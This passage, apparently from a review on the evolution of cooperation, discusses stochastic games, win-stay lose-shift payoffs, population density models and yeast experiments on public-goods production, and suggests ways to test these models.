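Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, combined a changing resource with repeated encounters and found that cooperation can survive even if every state is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In their main example, helping always costs 1 and gives the partner 2 if both players cooperated in the previous round, or 1.2 otherwise. In simulated populations of 100, players cooperated little when the benefit was fixed at either value, but almost fully when it depended on what they had done.

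Suppose two win-stay, lose-shift players are cooperating and one defects once. Both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. Over these three rounds, the player who defected earns:

| | Benefit always 2 | Benefit always 1.2 | Benefit depends on the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects while the partner cooperates | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both cooperate again | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
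| Total | 3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Total if it had kept cooperating | 3 | 0.6 | 3 |

When both players use win-stay, lose-shift, a single defection leads to one round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. If cooperating costs 1, a player who defects once breaks even when the benefit is always 2 and gains when it is always 1.2. The player loses 0.8 when the benefit is 2 after mutual cooperation and 1.2 otherwise, because the benefit is still low when cooperation resumes. In general, win-stay, lose-shift is stable in this changing game if 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c, where b₁ and b₂ are the higher and lower benefits and c is the cost of cooperating.

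Among simple rules for moving between two states of a game, cooperation evolved only if mutual cooperation led to the better state and mutual defection to the worse one. In a version with four players and five states, 90% cooperated if a single defection immediately removed the whole gain from cooperation, 68 to 77% if the damage came gradually or late, and only 15% if the benefits stayed high whatever anyone did.

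Later work suggests that this result does not always hold. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) found that cooperation sometimes requires players to know the state of the resource, but is sometimes most common when they don't. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) reports that in structured populations, changes in the game can help cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but hinder it in public goods and snowdrift games.

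Reciprocity also works less well when players can't predict each other. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (*Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, 2010) simulated 1,024 players on a grid with fixed payoffs. Cooperation evolved at a mutation rate of 0.5% per gene, and defection evolved at 5%. They concluded that defecting is best when surroundings change too fast for past encounters to be a useful guide.

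### Harsh environments and empty sites

Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, kept b and c fixed and let the population density change. Each site in a habitat holds a cooperator, a defector or nobody. An individual meets its own type with probability m, and otherwise a random site, which may be empty. In an empty site there is nobody to help or to be exploited by, so the payoff is zero. If a share N of the sites is occupied, cooperators do better than defectors when rb > c, with

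r = m / [m + (1 − m)N].

This is Hamilton's rule again, with r equal to m in a full habitat. As the population thins out, r rises because random meetings, in which defectors can exploit cooperators, become rarer. With b = 3, c = 1 and m = 0.2, cooperators do better when fewer than half of the sites are occupied.

A high death rate keeps density low. Suppose that individuals produce offspring at a rate of 1 plus their payoff, and that the young scatter at random and survive only if they land on an empty site. For b = 3, c = 1 and m = 0.2, the model then gives:

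| Death rate | Sites filled by defectors alone | Sites filled by cooperators alone | Outcome if both are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 86% | Only defectors remain |
| 0.6 | 40% | 77% | 17% of the population cooperate |
| 1.0 | None | 57% | 83% cooperate |
| 1.2 | None | 42% | Only cooperators remain |

At a death rate of 1 or more, defectors can't survive alone. Zhang and Hui therefore suggest that cooperators may colonise harsh places first and defectors may follow, whereas in the usual account cooperators have to invade a population of defectors. With other values, the two types can cycle, or the whole population can die out.

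Cooperators still need assortment in harsh conditions, because if m is zero, r is zero at every density and cooperators never do better. The model also assumes that the young settle far from home, which avoids the competition between relatives that can cancel the advantage of helping them. If the young stayed close, low density might help cooperators less.

### What to measure

To show that changing payoffs sustain cooperation, a researcher would have to measure all four payoffs in at least two conditions, because a changing environment is not enough evidence. Turner and Chao measured all four for their virus, but in only one condition. If partners meet once and at random, the researcher should mainly check whether cooperating ever becomes better than defecting for the cooperator itself.

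The speed of change also affects whether cooperators survive. Hilbe and colleagues cite a model by Gokhale and Hauert in which cooperators typically died out when conditions changed slowly, even if they would have survived in the average environment. Conditions that favour cooperators have to return before their numbers fall too low to recover.

Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, tracked both sides of such a feedback in 60 mixed cultures of yeast that do and don't make invertase. They diluted the cultures every day and measured the density and the share of producers for five days. On a plot of density against producer share, the cultures spiralled towards a point where about 9% of cells were producers. Cultures that started at too low a density died out, even though the share of producers in them was rising. Mixed cultures were almost as dense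 as pure cultures of producers but more fragile. After a single 32,000-fold dilution, all six pure cultures recovered and all six mixed ones died.

The spirals are good evidence that density and cooperation affect each other, but they don't show that this feedback keeps producers alive. As *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* points out, rare producers have a growth advantage anyway. A better test would let density vary in some cultures and hold it constant at the same average in others. If producers survive equally well in both, the fluctuations do not sustain them.

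Researchers could also test Stewart and Plotkin's model with microbes, by freezing samples and later comparing the costs and benefits of cooperation in ancestors and descendants. In *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve* (Lindsay, Holder and colleagues, 2024), yeast evolved to make more invertase despite strong competition from non-producers. This confirms that the amount of help can evolve, but yeast cells don't keep track of partners as Stewart and Plotkin's players do.

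Feigel's model would be the hardest to test. Researchers would have to find out whether animals in alliances act at random and lose nothing by joining. They would then have to compare groups that live under the same conditions now but had different histories, which the model predicts will differ in sociability. But different histories also leave groups with different sizes, degrees of relatedness and habits, any of which could explain a difference in sociability.
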